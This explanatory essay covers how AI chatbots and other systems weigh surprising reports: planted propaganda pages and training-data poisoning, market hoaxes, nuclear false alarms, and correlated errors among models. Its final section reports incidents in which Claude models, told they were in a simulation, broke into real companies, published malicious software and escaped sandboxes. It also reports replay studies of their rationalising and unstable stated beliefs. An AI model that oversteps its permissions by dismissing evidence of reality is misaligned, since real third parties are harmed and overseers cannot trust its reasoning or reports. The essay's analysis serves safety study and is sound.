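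Gemini 3 Pro detected 80% of the false details in the questions but chose the right answer 55% of the time. Grok 4 detected 59% and still did best, because its searches often found the correct facts. Finding a good source was therefore more useful than detecting the false details.

### How planted pages reach a model

Someone without access to a chatbot's model can still get it to repeat a false story by publishing web pages that closely match the questions people are likely to ask. A search engine indexes the pages, the chatbot's search returns them, and the model summarises them along with the other results. Marketers call the legal version of this generative engine optimisation. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that political campaigns and influence operations now write material specifically for chatbots to repeat.

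Planting false stories online for language models to find works best when nobody else has written about the subject. A search for an invented speech by a minor politician may return only the forger's own pages. In August 2025, NewsGuard asked ten chatbots whether Igor Grosu, the leader of Moldova's parliament, had compared his compatriots to a flock of sheep. Six repeated the false claim as fact, according to The Decoder. The story came from the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites run from Moscow.

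That network published about 3.6 million items in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to Mezha's *ChatGPT, Meta AI та інші чат-боти брешуть вдвічі частіше*. The sites are awkward for people to use, so researchers think they are meant for AI systems. This is plausible but unproven, since producing many poor pages could also be a way to impress whoever pays for them. Blocking the sites only partly helps. After Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting them directly in March 2025, it cited the network's posts on the Russian social media platform VK instead.

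Breaking news creates a similar gap for a few hours or days. Sam Stockwell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, thinks chatbots probably rely on social media when an event is too recent for their training data, according to Bangla Mirror News' *AI platforms reference Nigel Farage more than other leaders* (2026). In late October 2026, a video that AI had probably altered made a baseless accusation against a candidate in Texas. Google's AI Overview, Gemini and Copilot repeated the accusation when NewsGuard first tested them, but cited fact-checks once the video was debunked, according to UA.News' *Nearly 40% of election chatbot answers contained errors*. Microsoft explained that reliable information had been scarce at first.

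Abu-Fadel also describes research by Morgan Wack (University of Zurich) and colleagues on false stories with little credible coverage. Models rejected 93% of the stories that a certified fact-checker had examined and 76% of the others. The fact-checks may have caused the difference, but fact-checkers may also choose stories that are easier to disprove.

Planted pages can also affect a model's weights during training, because developers copy much of their training text from the web and their filters can't check every statement in it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) compiled 118 million articles from state media. In English web collections, state outlets under government editorial control have become much more common over the past decade relative to independent state broadcasters. They are also over-represented in collections for languages with little text online, such as Belarusian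 and Uyghur. These outlets can publish true stories, so the findings measure a model's exposure to them, not the number of falsehoods it has learned.

*Misinformation Without Triggers* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) measured how false documents in training data affect language models. Earlier studies of such poisoning mostly hid a trigger phrase in the text, so that the model misbehaved only when somebody used the phrase. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on false documents without a trigger and compared them with models trained on matching true ones. When asked directly, the models trained on false documents chose the planted answer at least 95.8% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, the planted choice became only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more common.

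The small effect on the game is partly reassuring, but it also means that a model's answer to a factual question is a poor guide to what it will do. Later training on true documents restored the correct answer but not the decisions that depended on it. If a route planner's model had learned a false report about the bridge, its operators would have to check the routes it chose as well as its answer to "Is the bridge open?"

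### Two false headlines and the markets

Trading firms used programs to read the news long before chatbots existed. These programs scan headlines for certain words or estimate whether a story is good or bad for prices, and can place an order in a fraction of a second. Other trading programs react only to prices.

At 1:07 p.m. Eastern time on 23 April 2013, the Associated Press's Twitter account falsely reported that there had been two explosions at the White House and that President Barack Obama was injured. Hackers had taken over the account, and a group called the Syrian Electronic Army claimed responsibility. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, began to fall at 1:08 and had lost about 150 points, or 1%, by 1:10. The broader S&P 500 index had lost about $136 billion at its lowest point. AP staff announced that the account had been hacked, the White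 House said that the president was fine, and by 1:13 the Dow had recovered nearly all its loss.

The message came from the AP's real account, so a program that checked only the sender would have accepted it. The account's long record of accuracy also gave little protection, because the AP's journalists had built that record, not whoever had stolen the password. But the message's wording was slightly unlike the agency's usual style, and no other news organisation reported an explosion, even though the building was full of reporters.

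The speed of the fall suggests that algorithms played a large part, and many traders blamed them at the time. But public accounts don't show how much of the selling came from programs that read the tweet, programs that reacted to falling prices, or people. Programs can also deepen a fall without selling, by withdrawing their offers to buy when prices move quickly.

On 7 April 2025, a false headline with good news about US tariffs spread on X. American shares had lost about a tenth of their value in the previous two trading days, after President Donald Trump announced sweeping tariffs. That morning on Fox News, an interviewer asked Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett whether the president would consider a 90-day pause, and Hassett avoided a clear answer. Shortly after 10:10 a.m., posts on X falsely claimed Hassett had said that Trump was considering a pause for every country except China.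 One came from Walter Bloomberg, a widely followed account with no connection to the news company Bloomberg.

CNBC put the claim in an on-screen banner, and Reuters published a headline based on that banner. The S&P 500, which had been down by as much as 4.7% that morning, rose to a gain of 3.4%. The White House denied the report within about half an hour, and the index fell back, ending the day 0.2% lower. CNBC acknowledged that it had broadcast unconfirmed information, and Reuters withdrew its story.

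The role of algorithms is less clear here than in 2013. News-reading programs may have bought first, but the rise lasted long enough for people to buy too, and journalists had repeated the claim on television. A program that required reports from two reputable outlets would also have accepted the claim, because Reuters had relied on CNBC. The headline misreported what Hassett said, but it was close to what Trump announced two days later, when he paused many of the tariffs for 90 days and raised those on China. The S&P 500 rose by 9.5% after that announcement.

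Waiting would have prevented most of the losses on both days. A fund that waits three minutes for confirmation will not sell because of a hoax, but it will sell later than its rivals when the report is true. The relief agency can more easily wait three minutes, so it has good reason not to act as quickly as a trading program.

### Checks that reduce both errors

A general instruction to be more sceptical would have helped Meta AI with the story about Ukrainian soldiers but would not have improved ChatGPT's answer about Maduro. A more sceptical model assigns a lower probability to every surprising report, true or false, so it repeats fewer falsehoods but denies more real events. Greater trust has the opposite effect. A good check gives different results for true and false reports, so it can reduce both kinds of error.

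A language model can check a report of a surprising event by searching for a second report by a journalist with direct knowledge. Suppose that the event starts with a probability of 1%. If it happened, a search finds such a report 95% of the time. If it didn't, a search finds something that looks like one 0.1% of the time. Finding what looks like such a report then raises the probability to 91%, and finding none lowers it to about 0.05%. These figures are invented, and they apply only if journalists have had time to write. If only 10% of real events produced a second report within a minute, finding none in the first minute would lower the probability only from 1% to 0.9%.

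A model should therefore search whenever the answer could have changed since its cutoff, not only when the question seems plausible. It also has to check that the pages it finds are about the exact fact in question. In the study of BBC news, the models gave 1,497 wrong answers. In 39% of these, the search failed to find relevant material, and in another 33% the model relied on a page about a similar but different fact. One question asked what share of the world's merchant sailors were Indian. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but a model found an English-language page that gave 10–12% and answered 10%.

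Checking dates helps a system deal with both outdated facts and old false claims. For each source, it needs the date of the event, the date the page appeared and the period its figures cover. Gemini got the period wrong in Full Fact's ten-week test, when it was asked how many migrants had reached Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026. TRT Haber reports that it subtracted July's arrivals from a total that ran to 1 August. The subtraction was correct, but the answer still included arrivals on 1 August.

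Small errors about dates can matter a great deal. A study for Innovating for the Public Good, an American nonprofit, found that 13.9% of chatbot answers about how to vote in October 2026 were outdated or inaccurate, according to NPR. Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for Michigan that were later than the real ones. Anthropic responded that part of the study used a connection meant for developers, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said a separate comparison with the web version produced similar results.

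Tracing a story to its first report would have exposed three of the fabrications above. The story about soldiers in France leads to a video that *Le Point* never made, and the tariff headline leads to an interview in which Hassett did not say what the headline claimed. The story about the flock of sheep leads to the Pravda network. Tracing can also confirm a surprising report. A system that traced the news about Maduro would have reached the American president's announcement. A system that knows where a story began can also avoid counting copies of one report as independent confirmation.

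Chatbots often make this tracing difficult. In February 2025, the Tow Center gave eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of 1,600 queries incorrectly and sometimes cited republished copies instead of the originals. According to NPR's report on the propaganda test, researchers at Washington University in St. Louis more recently found that the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI Overviews. A system should open each cited page and check that it contains the claim.

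Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher at the University of Washington Bothell, recommends asking a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer, because the second is usually better. This request sends the model back to the sources without hinting at a particular answer, whereas telling Gemini that its answer about the graves at Minab was wrong mainly prompted another guess.

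Better sources can make language models much better at fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a test in which models were given summaries of articles by the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact. The best set-up scored 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.27 without the summaries. But the summaries help only if a fact-checker has already examined the claim, and nobody will have done that for a report that a missile hit a bridge that morning.

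The relief agency's system can still open the three articles, note when each appeared, and look for the person who first reported the strike. If all three lead to the same anonymous post, the system should say that it has found no independent confirmation and give the time of its search. This leaves open whether the strike happened, and the system can search again before the lorries reach the turn-off.

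## When several sources agree

The relief agency's system opens the three articles about the bridge. The first embeds the drone clip, the second credits "video shared online" and the third cites the first. All three give the same wrong length for the bridge as the clip's caption. They all rest on that one clip, so an error in it would make all three wrong.

### Why independent reports multiply

Two sources are independent if, once we know whether an event happened, a report from one doesn't change how likely a report from the other is. Their reports of a real strike will still tend to appear together, because the strike causes both.

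Suppose the three outlets had instead sent reporters to three different villages near the bridge. Each outlet reports a strike with probability 0.9 if there has been one and 0.1 if there hasn't, so one report has a likelihood ratio of 9. If the outlets are independent, the probability that all three report a strike is 0.9³, or 0.729, if it happened and 0.1³, or 0.001, if it didn't. Together, the three reports have a likelihood ratio of 9 × 9 × 9, or 729. By Bayes' rule, they raise the probability of a strike from 1% to 88% without the clip, and to 99.5% with it.

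The actual articles are much weaker evidence. Suppose each outlet publishes four in five of the dramatic clips it sees from this district, without checking them. Once the clip exists, the articles are just as likely to appear whether or not a missile hit the bridge. Their likelihood ratio is 1, so the probability stays at the 23% that the clip alone supports. A system that multiplied the ratios as if the articles were independent would reach 99.5%, even though all its evidence came from the same forty seconds of video.

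An outlet that repeats a clip adds evidence if its editors reject false clips more often than true ones. If they publish 80% of true clips and 40% of false ones, publication has a likelihood ratio of 2 and raises the probability that the clip is true from 23% to 38%. Other outlets that rely on those editors add no further evidence.

If several reports give the same wrong length, that is good evidence of copying, because reporters who work separately are unlikely to make the same mistake. Agreement on a correct detail doesn't show whether they copied, since careful reporters who work separately will all get it right.

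Witnesses who have never spoken to each other can still make the same mistake. If a lorry burns in the middle of a bridge, people on both banks may see the smoke and honestly tell reporters that a missile hit the bridge. Tracing the articles to separate witnesses would not reveal the error.

### One fault behind every report

To allow for such cases, let c be the probability of a common cause that makes every source report a strike, whether or not there was one. It might be a burning lorry, a planted story or a hacked news agency. Otherwise, with probability 1 − c, the sources behave independently. Each reports a real strike with probability t and an imaginary one with probability f. If the system consults k sources and all of them report a strike, then

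likelihood ratio = [(1 − c)tᵏ + c] / [(1 − c)fᵏ + c]

The table uses t = 0.9, f = 0.1 and c = 0.01. The last column starts from a 1% probability of a strike and leaves out the clip.

| Sources, all reporting a strike | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 1% common cause | Probability of a strike with the common cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 8 | 8% |
| 2 | 81 | 41 | 29% |
| 3 | 729 | 67 | 40% |
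| 4 | 6,561 | 65 | 40% |
| 5 | 59,049 | 59 | 37% |
| 10 | 3.5 billion | 36 | 26% |

The ratio stops rising after three sources because three separate mistakes are much less likely than one common cause. The denominator is already close to 0.01 and can't fall below it, while the numerator keeps falling because each source misses one real strike in ten. Ten sources would all report a real strike only about 36% of the time, even counting the common cause, but the common cause always produces ten reports. Complete agreement among ten such sources is therefore partly evidence that something has affected them all.

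The fall depends on how often the sources miss real events. If t is 0.99, the ratio is 95 for four sources and still 91 for ten. But even if the sources never missed a strike, the ratio could not exceed 1/c, or 100. This is the same ceiling on a report's likelihood ratio as before, because c is the part of the false-report rate that more sources can't reduce.

Lowering c is usually better than adding sources. If the system can rule out enough common causes to bring c down to 0.1%, three sources give a ratio of 365 instead of 67. The agency needed a ratio of 9,801 to accuse an army publicly, which no number of agreeing sources can provide unless c is below about one in 9,800.

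The formula assumes that the common cause affects either all the sources or none, which can give absurd results. If nine of the ten sources report a strike and one doesn't, the formula rules out the common cause and gives a likelihood ratio of about 43 million, even though a forger might have failed to reach the tenth outlet. A system should therefore also allow for faults that affect only some of its sources.

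### Unanimous witnesses

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in several settings, including the identity parade, in which police ask a witness to pick out a culprit from a line of people. The paper uses error rates from an earlier experiment, in which witnesses failed to pick a guilty suspect 48% of the time. When the culprit was absent, witnesses picked somebody 80% of the time, so an innocent suspect in a line of six would have about a 13% chance of being picked.

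They then assumed that one parade in 100 is biased, for example because the suspect stands out from the others, and that witnesses at a biased parade pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If the probability of guilt starts at 50%, one identification raises it to 79% and three unanimous identifications raise it to 94%. It never reaches 95%, and it falls to 88% with five unanimous identifications and 59% with ten.

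The probability of guilt falls steeply as more witnesses agree because individual witnesses are often wrong. Ten witnesses at an unbiased parade would all pick a guilty suspect only about once in 700 times, so unanimous agreement among ten is hard to explain without bias. Even if only one parade in 10,000 is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five unanimous witnesses, and ten are slightly less convincing than three.

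The result also assumes, for simplicity, that the bias affects every witness or none, is equally common for guilty and innocent suspects, and removes all the value of an identification. Gunn and colleagues acknowledge that police might run the parade properly for some witnesses, and that real bias varies in degree. In a similar example about the origin of a Roman pot, they point out that if a faulty test can still discriminate somewhat, confidence falls at first but rises again with enough results. Their exact figures shouldn't be carried over to courts or news feeds, but the mechanism applies wherever one fault can produce agreement more reliably than the truth does.

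Repeating a check on the same machine helps only up to a point, as Gunn and colleagues show with an example from cryptography. A standard test for prime numbers accepts a non-prime number with probability at most one in four per round, so at most 4⁻ᵏ after k rounds. But a memory error could make the program accept every number, and they estimated the probability of such an error at 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ after a month without a restart. The 4⁻ᵏ limit falls to that level after about 21 rounds, and further rounds on the same machine hardly help.

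### The American alarm of 9 November 1979

Missile-warning officers have faced the same problem with a few minutes to solve it. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a mass Soviet missile attack. It also appeared on screens at the Pentagon's military command centre and at the headquarters of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled American bombers and land-based missiles.

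The screens agreed because they all got their data from NORAD's computers. Data from a test scenario had entered the live warning system. The scenario simulated an attack, so the launches on the screens also formed a believable pattern.

*NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos to President Jimmy Carter, includes an account by the defence secretary, Harold Brown, of how the sensors contradicted NORAD's display. The infrared satellites and the radars were working normally. The satellites showed no launches, and the radars showed no missiles from submarines, although the display showed more than 200 on their way. Some of this sensor data reached the other command centres without passing through NORAD's computers, and officers there noticed the contradictions within a minute. A conference of the command centres judged the attack false less than six minutes after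 the first alarm.

By then the alarm had already had effects. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, and that the plane from which the president would direct a nuclear war took off without him. It also quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, who later became defence secretary. According to Gates, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was told of 250 missiles, then of 2,200. He was a minute away from calling Carter when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing.

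Brown told Carter that the event worried him but that, overall, the system had worked as designed. He was the official responsible for the system, so he had reason to be reassuring. His version is hard to reconcile with a later posting by the National Security Archive. According to the posting's headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after 1,400 missiles had appeared on its screens. In 1985 the GAO, the US Congress's auditing office, testified that false warnings in this period had brought American forces "uncomfortably close to premature reactions".

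The check could also have failed by coincidence. On 15 March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines in a training exercise, and one seemed to be heading for the United States, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). If the test data had appeared during that exercise, the sensors would have shown real launches. According to the Archive's summary of his criticism, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the outcome might have been worse during a Soviet missile test or a political crisis.

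Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape, an account the Archive calls a distortion. Hartinger (1980), a letter from NORAD's commander, reported that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The Air Force then built a separate test centre for $16 million, so nobody would have to run tests on the live system.

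Seven months later a faulty chip caused two more alarms. NORAD constantly tested the lines to the other command centres by sending messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros for the numbers of missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two senators, describes how officers recognised the error on 3 June. The sensors showed nothing, the reported launches followed no logical pattern, and different command centres had different numbers. Only the first of these clues would have exposed the test scenario of 1979.

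Both times in June, bomber crews had started their engines by the time officers were sure the alarm was false. The Strategic Air Command then told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's data with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews. An AI system can make the same kind of comparison if it keeps access to both the raw feed and another program's summary of it.

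### The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the centre south of Moscow that validated such warnings. Four more reports followed.

All five launch reports came from the same satellite. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, calculated that the satellite, an American missile field in Montana and the sun were almost exactly in line when the alarm sounded. They infer that high clouds reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors, where it registered as the glow of rocket engines. The number of reported launches grew as the sun lit different clouds. If they are right, the later reports did little to confirm the first, because the same alignment had produced them all.

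Petrov had expected any American attack to be massive and thought that nobody would start a war with five missiles, so he treated the warning as false. A fault in a new system of doubtful reliability was much more likely to produce a warning of five launches than a real attack was. But the same reasoning would have led to the wrong conclusion in 1979, when the false warning showed an attack as large as a real one.

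The ground radar was the independent check. According to the magazine Physics Today, it showed nothing unusual, but it could have detected missiles only some minutes after the satellite could. Until then, the radar screen would have been empty whether or not there was an attack, so it was no evidence against one. Petrov therefore had to decide whether to wait for the radar to settle the question. When the radar still showed nothing after missiles should have appeared over the horizon, it was clear that there were none.

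The next year, the Soviet Union apparently also began watching the American missile fields with a satellite in a different orbit, according to Forden and colleagues. The two viewing angles were so different that at least one view would always be free of reflections. This removes the sun's position as a shared cause of error, although both satellites still use infrared light.

### Confirmation by a different kind of sensor

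American planners have a rule called "dual phenomenology", which means confirming a launch with sensors that work on different physical principles. Satellites detect the heat of the burning rocket motor, and radars then detect radio waves reflected by the missile. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble a burning motor in infrared, but it doesn't produce a moving object on radar.

The infrared sensors needed such a check. They have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so other sources of heat often set them off. According to Hart and Goldwater, in the 18 months to the end of June 1980 the command centres held 147 conferences, nearly two a week, about detections that might have threatened North America, and none of those detections was an attack.

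Requiring two kinds of evidence also makes officers more likely to miss a real attack. Suppose satellites and radars each detect 90% of attacks and each give a false alarm on 10% of doubtful occasions, independently of each other. If officers require both, they get false alarms on only 1% of those occasions, but they confirm only 81% of attacks. If they accept either, they catch 99% of attacks but get false alarms on 19% of those occasions.

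Short warning times make the choice harder. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to travel from the Soviet Union to the United States, but one launched from a submarine near the coast can arrive much sooner and may destroy the radars or command posts. *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026) examines a 2011 American instruction that handles this trade-off differently for different users. It requires warnings of an attack on North America to be unambiguous. For forces in a war zone, speed comes first, and commanders accept more false reports because they have so little time to take cover.

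The same instruction acknowledges that nobody can eliminate false reports entirely. It rates a type of sensor "green" if that type covers at least 75% of the area from which a threat might come. If infrared and radar each covered 75%, their overlap could be as small as 50% of the area. Launches in the rest of the area might then lack a second confirmation, even though both types were rated green.

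Two kinds of sensor can also send their data through the same equipment. In 1979 the satellites and radars worked, but NORAD's computer displayed launches that neither had detected. Independent sensors helped only because some of their data reached people by another route. Both kinds can also correctly detect a missile without showing why it was launched, as in the exercise of March 1980, when the missiles were real.

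At the bridge, a vibration sensor on one of the piers could confirm the drone's video. A missile that hit the deck would shake the pier, while smoke pots would not. A lorry crash might also shake the pier and start a fire, so some doubt would remain even if the sensor and the video agreed. If the sensor's data and the video passed through the same online account, someone with one stolen password could falsify both.

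### Whether several AI models are separate witnesses

The agency could also show the clip to three AI models from different companies and accept the majority answer. This helps less than three independent checks would, because the models often make the same mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another, answered by 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design chose the same wrong answer more often. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

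Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as models. But shared errors mislead a system that counts votes whether they come from shared training data or from models making the same tempting mistake separately.

Agreement between two models is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors are independent and random, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. Now suppose both are wrong on 12% of questions instead of 4%, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as in the first collection. An answer they agree on is then right only 91% of the time. That is still better than one model's 80%, but the chance of error is more than four times as large as it would be with independent errors.

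Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

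If n equally good forecasts have errors with correlation r, their average is about as accurate as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to 1.2 independent ones, and adding more such models would never raise that above 1.3. Three people with a correlation of 0.2 would be equivalent to 2.1 independent forecasters.

The comparison with people may exaggerate the difference, because the human range comes from earlier research rather than from the same 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since all sensible forecasters are wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and its size depends on the questions.

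Voting among models may even be less accurate than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right on more than 99% of questions. But when the models tested got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

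At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote couldn't identify which one. Weak models may have outvoted better ones, so shared errors may not explain the whole gap. The researchers knew which model was best only after marking the answers, whereas a system that reads breaking news usually has to choose a model before the truth is available.

Using one model to check another has a related weakness. A checker accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that models used as judges overrated less accurate models, especially those from the same company as the judge. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because they marked correct answers wrong when their own answers were mistaken.

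In the bridge case, the three models would share the same forty seconds of video as well as the same habits. If smoke pots made the bridge look damaged, the video could mislead all three models even if they had nothing else in common. The agency would learn more by giving a second model different evidence, such as the vibration sensor's record, without the clip or the first model's answer. If the two models then disagree, at least one is wrong or has misleading data, and the system should look for the reason before counting more votes.

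## Telling a real environment from a simulated one

The vibration sensor helps the relief agency because it doesn't depend on the video. An AI agent, meaning a model that can run commands and use other software, may have no such independent check. Developers train and test agents in simulated environments, which may contain an invented company with its own staff, files and passwords. The agent's instructions, the documents it reads and the output of its tools all reach it as text. A programmer can write that text in advance, or another model can generate it as the agent works.

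AI agents work in both simulated and real computer systems, and the text they see looks much the same in each. Deleting a customer's records is harmless in a simulation but could ruin a business on a real system. Operators usually tell the agent which kind of system it is in, but that statement, like any other input, can be wrong. In 2026, Claude models broke into real organisations after receiving a false one.

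### Four break-ins during tests

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three cases that began as capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and find hidden information. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live, and nobody had told the models which systems they could attack. Anthropic blamed a misunderstanding with Irregular, whose test environment it was using. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says its Claude models hacked three real companies during internal testing*, attributed the faulty set-up to Irregular.

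Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth case from January and a much longer analysis.

| Model | Signs that the target was real | What the model concluded | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Many working public websites and services | An elaborate simulated internet | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed |
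| Internal research model | Genuine security certificates, and later a real company's name | A replica of the whole internet, then a real company | Broke into one system, then stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A live website with real users | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued until it lost access |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Machines that seemed unrelated to its task | Part of the exercise | Continued until it had used up its allowance of text |

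The table shows that a model can be wrong about whether a system is real or whether it has permission to attack that system. The table doesn't rank the models, because they had different tasks and saw different evidence.

### Certificates, dates and a replica of the internet

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing its software on the real internet would be an attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the internet was simulated. According to Anthropic, its stated reasons were that it did not recognise the certificate authorities that vouched for the websites and that the computers' clocks showed a date in 2026.

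The date gave almost no evidence about whether the environment was real, because any model in use should expect a date after its training cutoff on both real and simulated computers. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 1. ChatGPT made a related mistake about time when it denied the capture of Maduro.

The unfamiliar certificate authorities were slightly stronger evidence of a simulation, because people who build closed networks often issue their own certificates. But new authorities also appear on the real internet after a model's training ends, and some companies replace websites' certificates with their own to inspect traffic.

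A fresh signature would have been a better test. When a program opens a secure connection, the website signs new data with its private key. A replica can copy the site's pages and public certificate but not that key, so it can't produce a signature that matches the genuine certificate. The test doesn't work if whoever built the environment has altered the agent's checking software or its list of trusted certificate authorities.

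The internal research model did run tests. Its target had shut down automatically partway through the task, and the model reached the internet while looking for it. The model found that a certificate authority's fingerprint exactly matched the publicly known one. It also found that a well-known public file store was missing and that one reply took only 0.155 seconds, which it considered too fast for a real connection. It concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the entire internet.

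This explanation should have started with a very low probability. Somebody would have had to rebuild much of the internet for one exercise, whereas a live connection required only a configuration mistake. More observations of the same kind also can't rule out a replica detailed enough to explain them all, as with the sceptical hypotheses discussed earlier. Mythos 5 had the same difficulty when real security scanners installed its software, and it took them for scripted actors in the exercise.

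Hundreds of actions later, the internal research model saw a real company's name, declared the system out of bounds and stopped. In July, Anthropic treated this as encouraging, but when it later replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had roughly even odds of stopping within 120. If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely.

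Opus 4.7 correctly judged that its target was a real company, with nearly the same name as the fictional target, but assumed that the company was taking part in the exercise. When researchers paused the transcript at various points and questioned the model, it called the company real in 89% of answers and claimed to have permission in 75%. When they asked who had given permission, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted.

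More evidence that the environment was real made little difference to Opus 4.7. The model acted against the company's system in about 69% of unmodified replays and 67% of replays where researchers had added a record showing that the business was years old. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and in most of those cases the model only read data. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

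The early version of Opus 4.6 also assumed that outside machines belonged to the exercise. It had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the test software prevented it from doing so.

### What happened when researchers changed the evidence

Anthropic showed each tool output from Mythos 5's run to a separate copy of the model, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the outputs to be evidence of a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly recognised such evidence in only 1% of its actions. It described the output as part of the simulation in 72% and did not address whether the system was real in 27%. For the period when the internal research model was testing the internet, the shares judged real were 66% in isolation and 31% during the run.

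These differences probably overstate the bias. The researchers asked the copies directly, while the original models could ignore the question. The copies also hadn't read the operator's statement that everything was simulated, which gave the original models a legitimate reason for doubt. A good simulation should also produce output that looks real when a model sees it one piece at a time.

Still, the combined evidence should have pointed to a live connection. Suppose that 1% of such exercises have a live connection by mistake, and that ten independent outputs are each twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. Together, the outputs raise the probability of a live connection from 1% to 91%, but a model that explains away each one separately keeps its estimate at 1%.

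Another experiment tested whether Mythos 5's actions depended on what it wrote about its environment. Researchers replayed the run from just before it committed to publishing the software, adding signs that the systems were real. Mythos 5 then wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it still acted outside its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, in about 45% of replays.

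If the model had been attacking only because it believed it was in a simulation, weakening that belief should have reduced the attacks. In these replays, only a line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet had a clear effect. With that line added, the model never published the software by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

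Its previous actions also seemed to make it more likely to continue. It never stopped without a reminder to stay within the permitted systems. A reminder immediately before its next action made it stop in 90% of replays, but this fell to 40% when three of its own turns came in between.

Anthropic tested newer models in simulated exercises that they could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In another set of tasks, which the models could not finish within their sandbox, Mythos 5 tried to get out in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

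In every severely harmful run of the first set, the model had written that the environment was fake in some way. In about a quarter of these runs by Mythos 5, it accepted that the infrastructure was real but thought the people and companies it met were bots or actors.

This pattern may arise because the models do harm when they think nothing is real, or because they write that nothing is real when they are already inclined to continue. The simulated exercises can't distinguish the two. They also may not predict behaviour on the live internet, because a model that called the exercises a simulation was right. The rates of harmful behaviour are likely to be higher than in a fixed test, because an automated auditor was actively trying to provoke it.

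### Why a stated belief is weak evidence

In its July account, Anthropic wrote that the models had acted under a false belief about their environment. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour doesn't match what its developers intend. In its September account, Anthropic blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. It also withdrew its strong claims about the models' beliefs, because it had based those claims only on what the models said they believed.

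Developers can read the reasoning a model writes before it acts, but this text may not reflect what the model believes. Suppose a model that believes it is in a simulation writes that it is in one 95% of the time, and a model that doubts this but is inclined to finish its task writes the same 80% of the time. The statement would then be only weak evidence of belief, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true ones for Mythos 5.

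Mythos 5's answers changed for reasons unrelated to the evidence. It admitted possible harm in 13% of answers when researchers asked an ordinary question, and in 27% when they described its reply as a private note. In one exchange, it put the probability that its target was real at 5%. When a researcher asked why it was proceeding anyway, it lowered the figure to 1–2% without seeing new evidence about the target.

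It also acknowledged possible real-world effects less often over time. It did so in up to 88% of answers soon after it committed to publishing the software, but in close to 0% by the time it published it.

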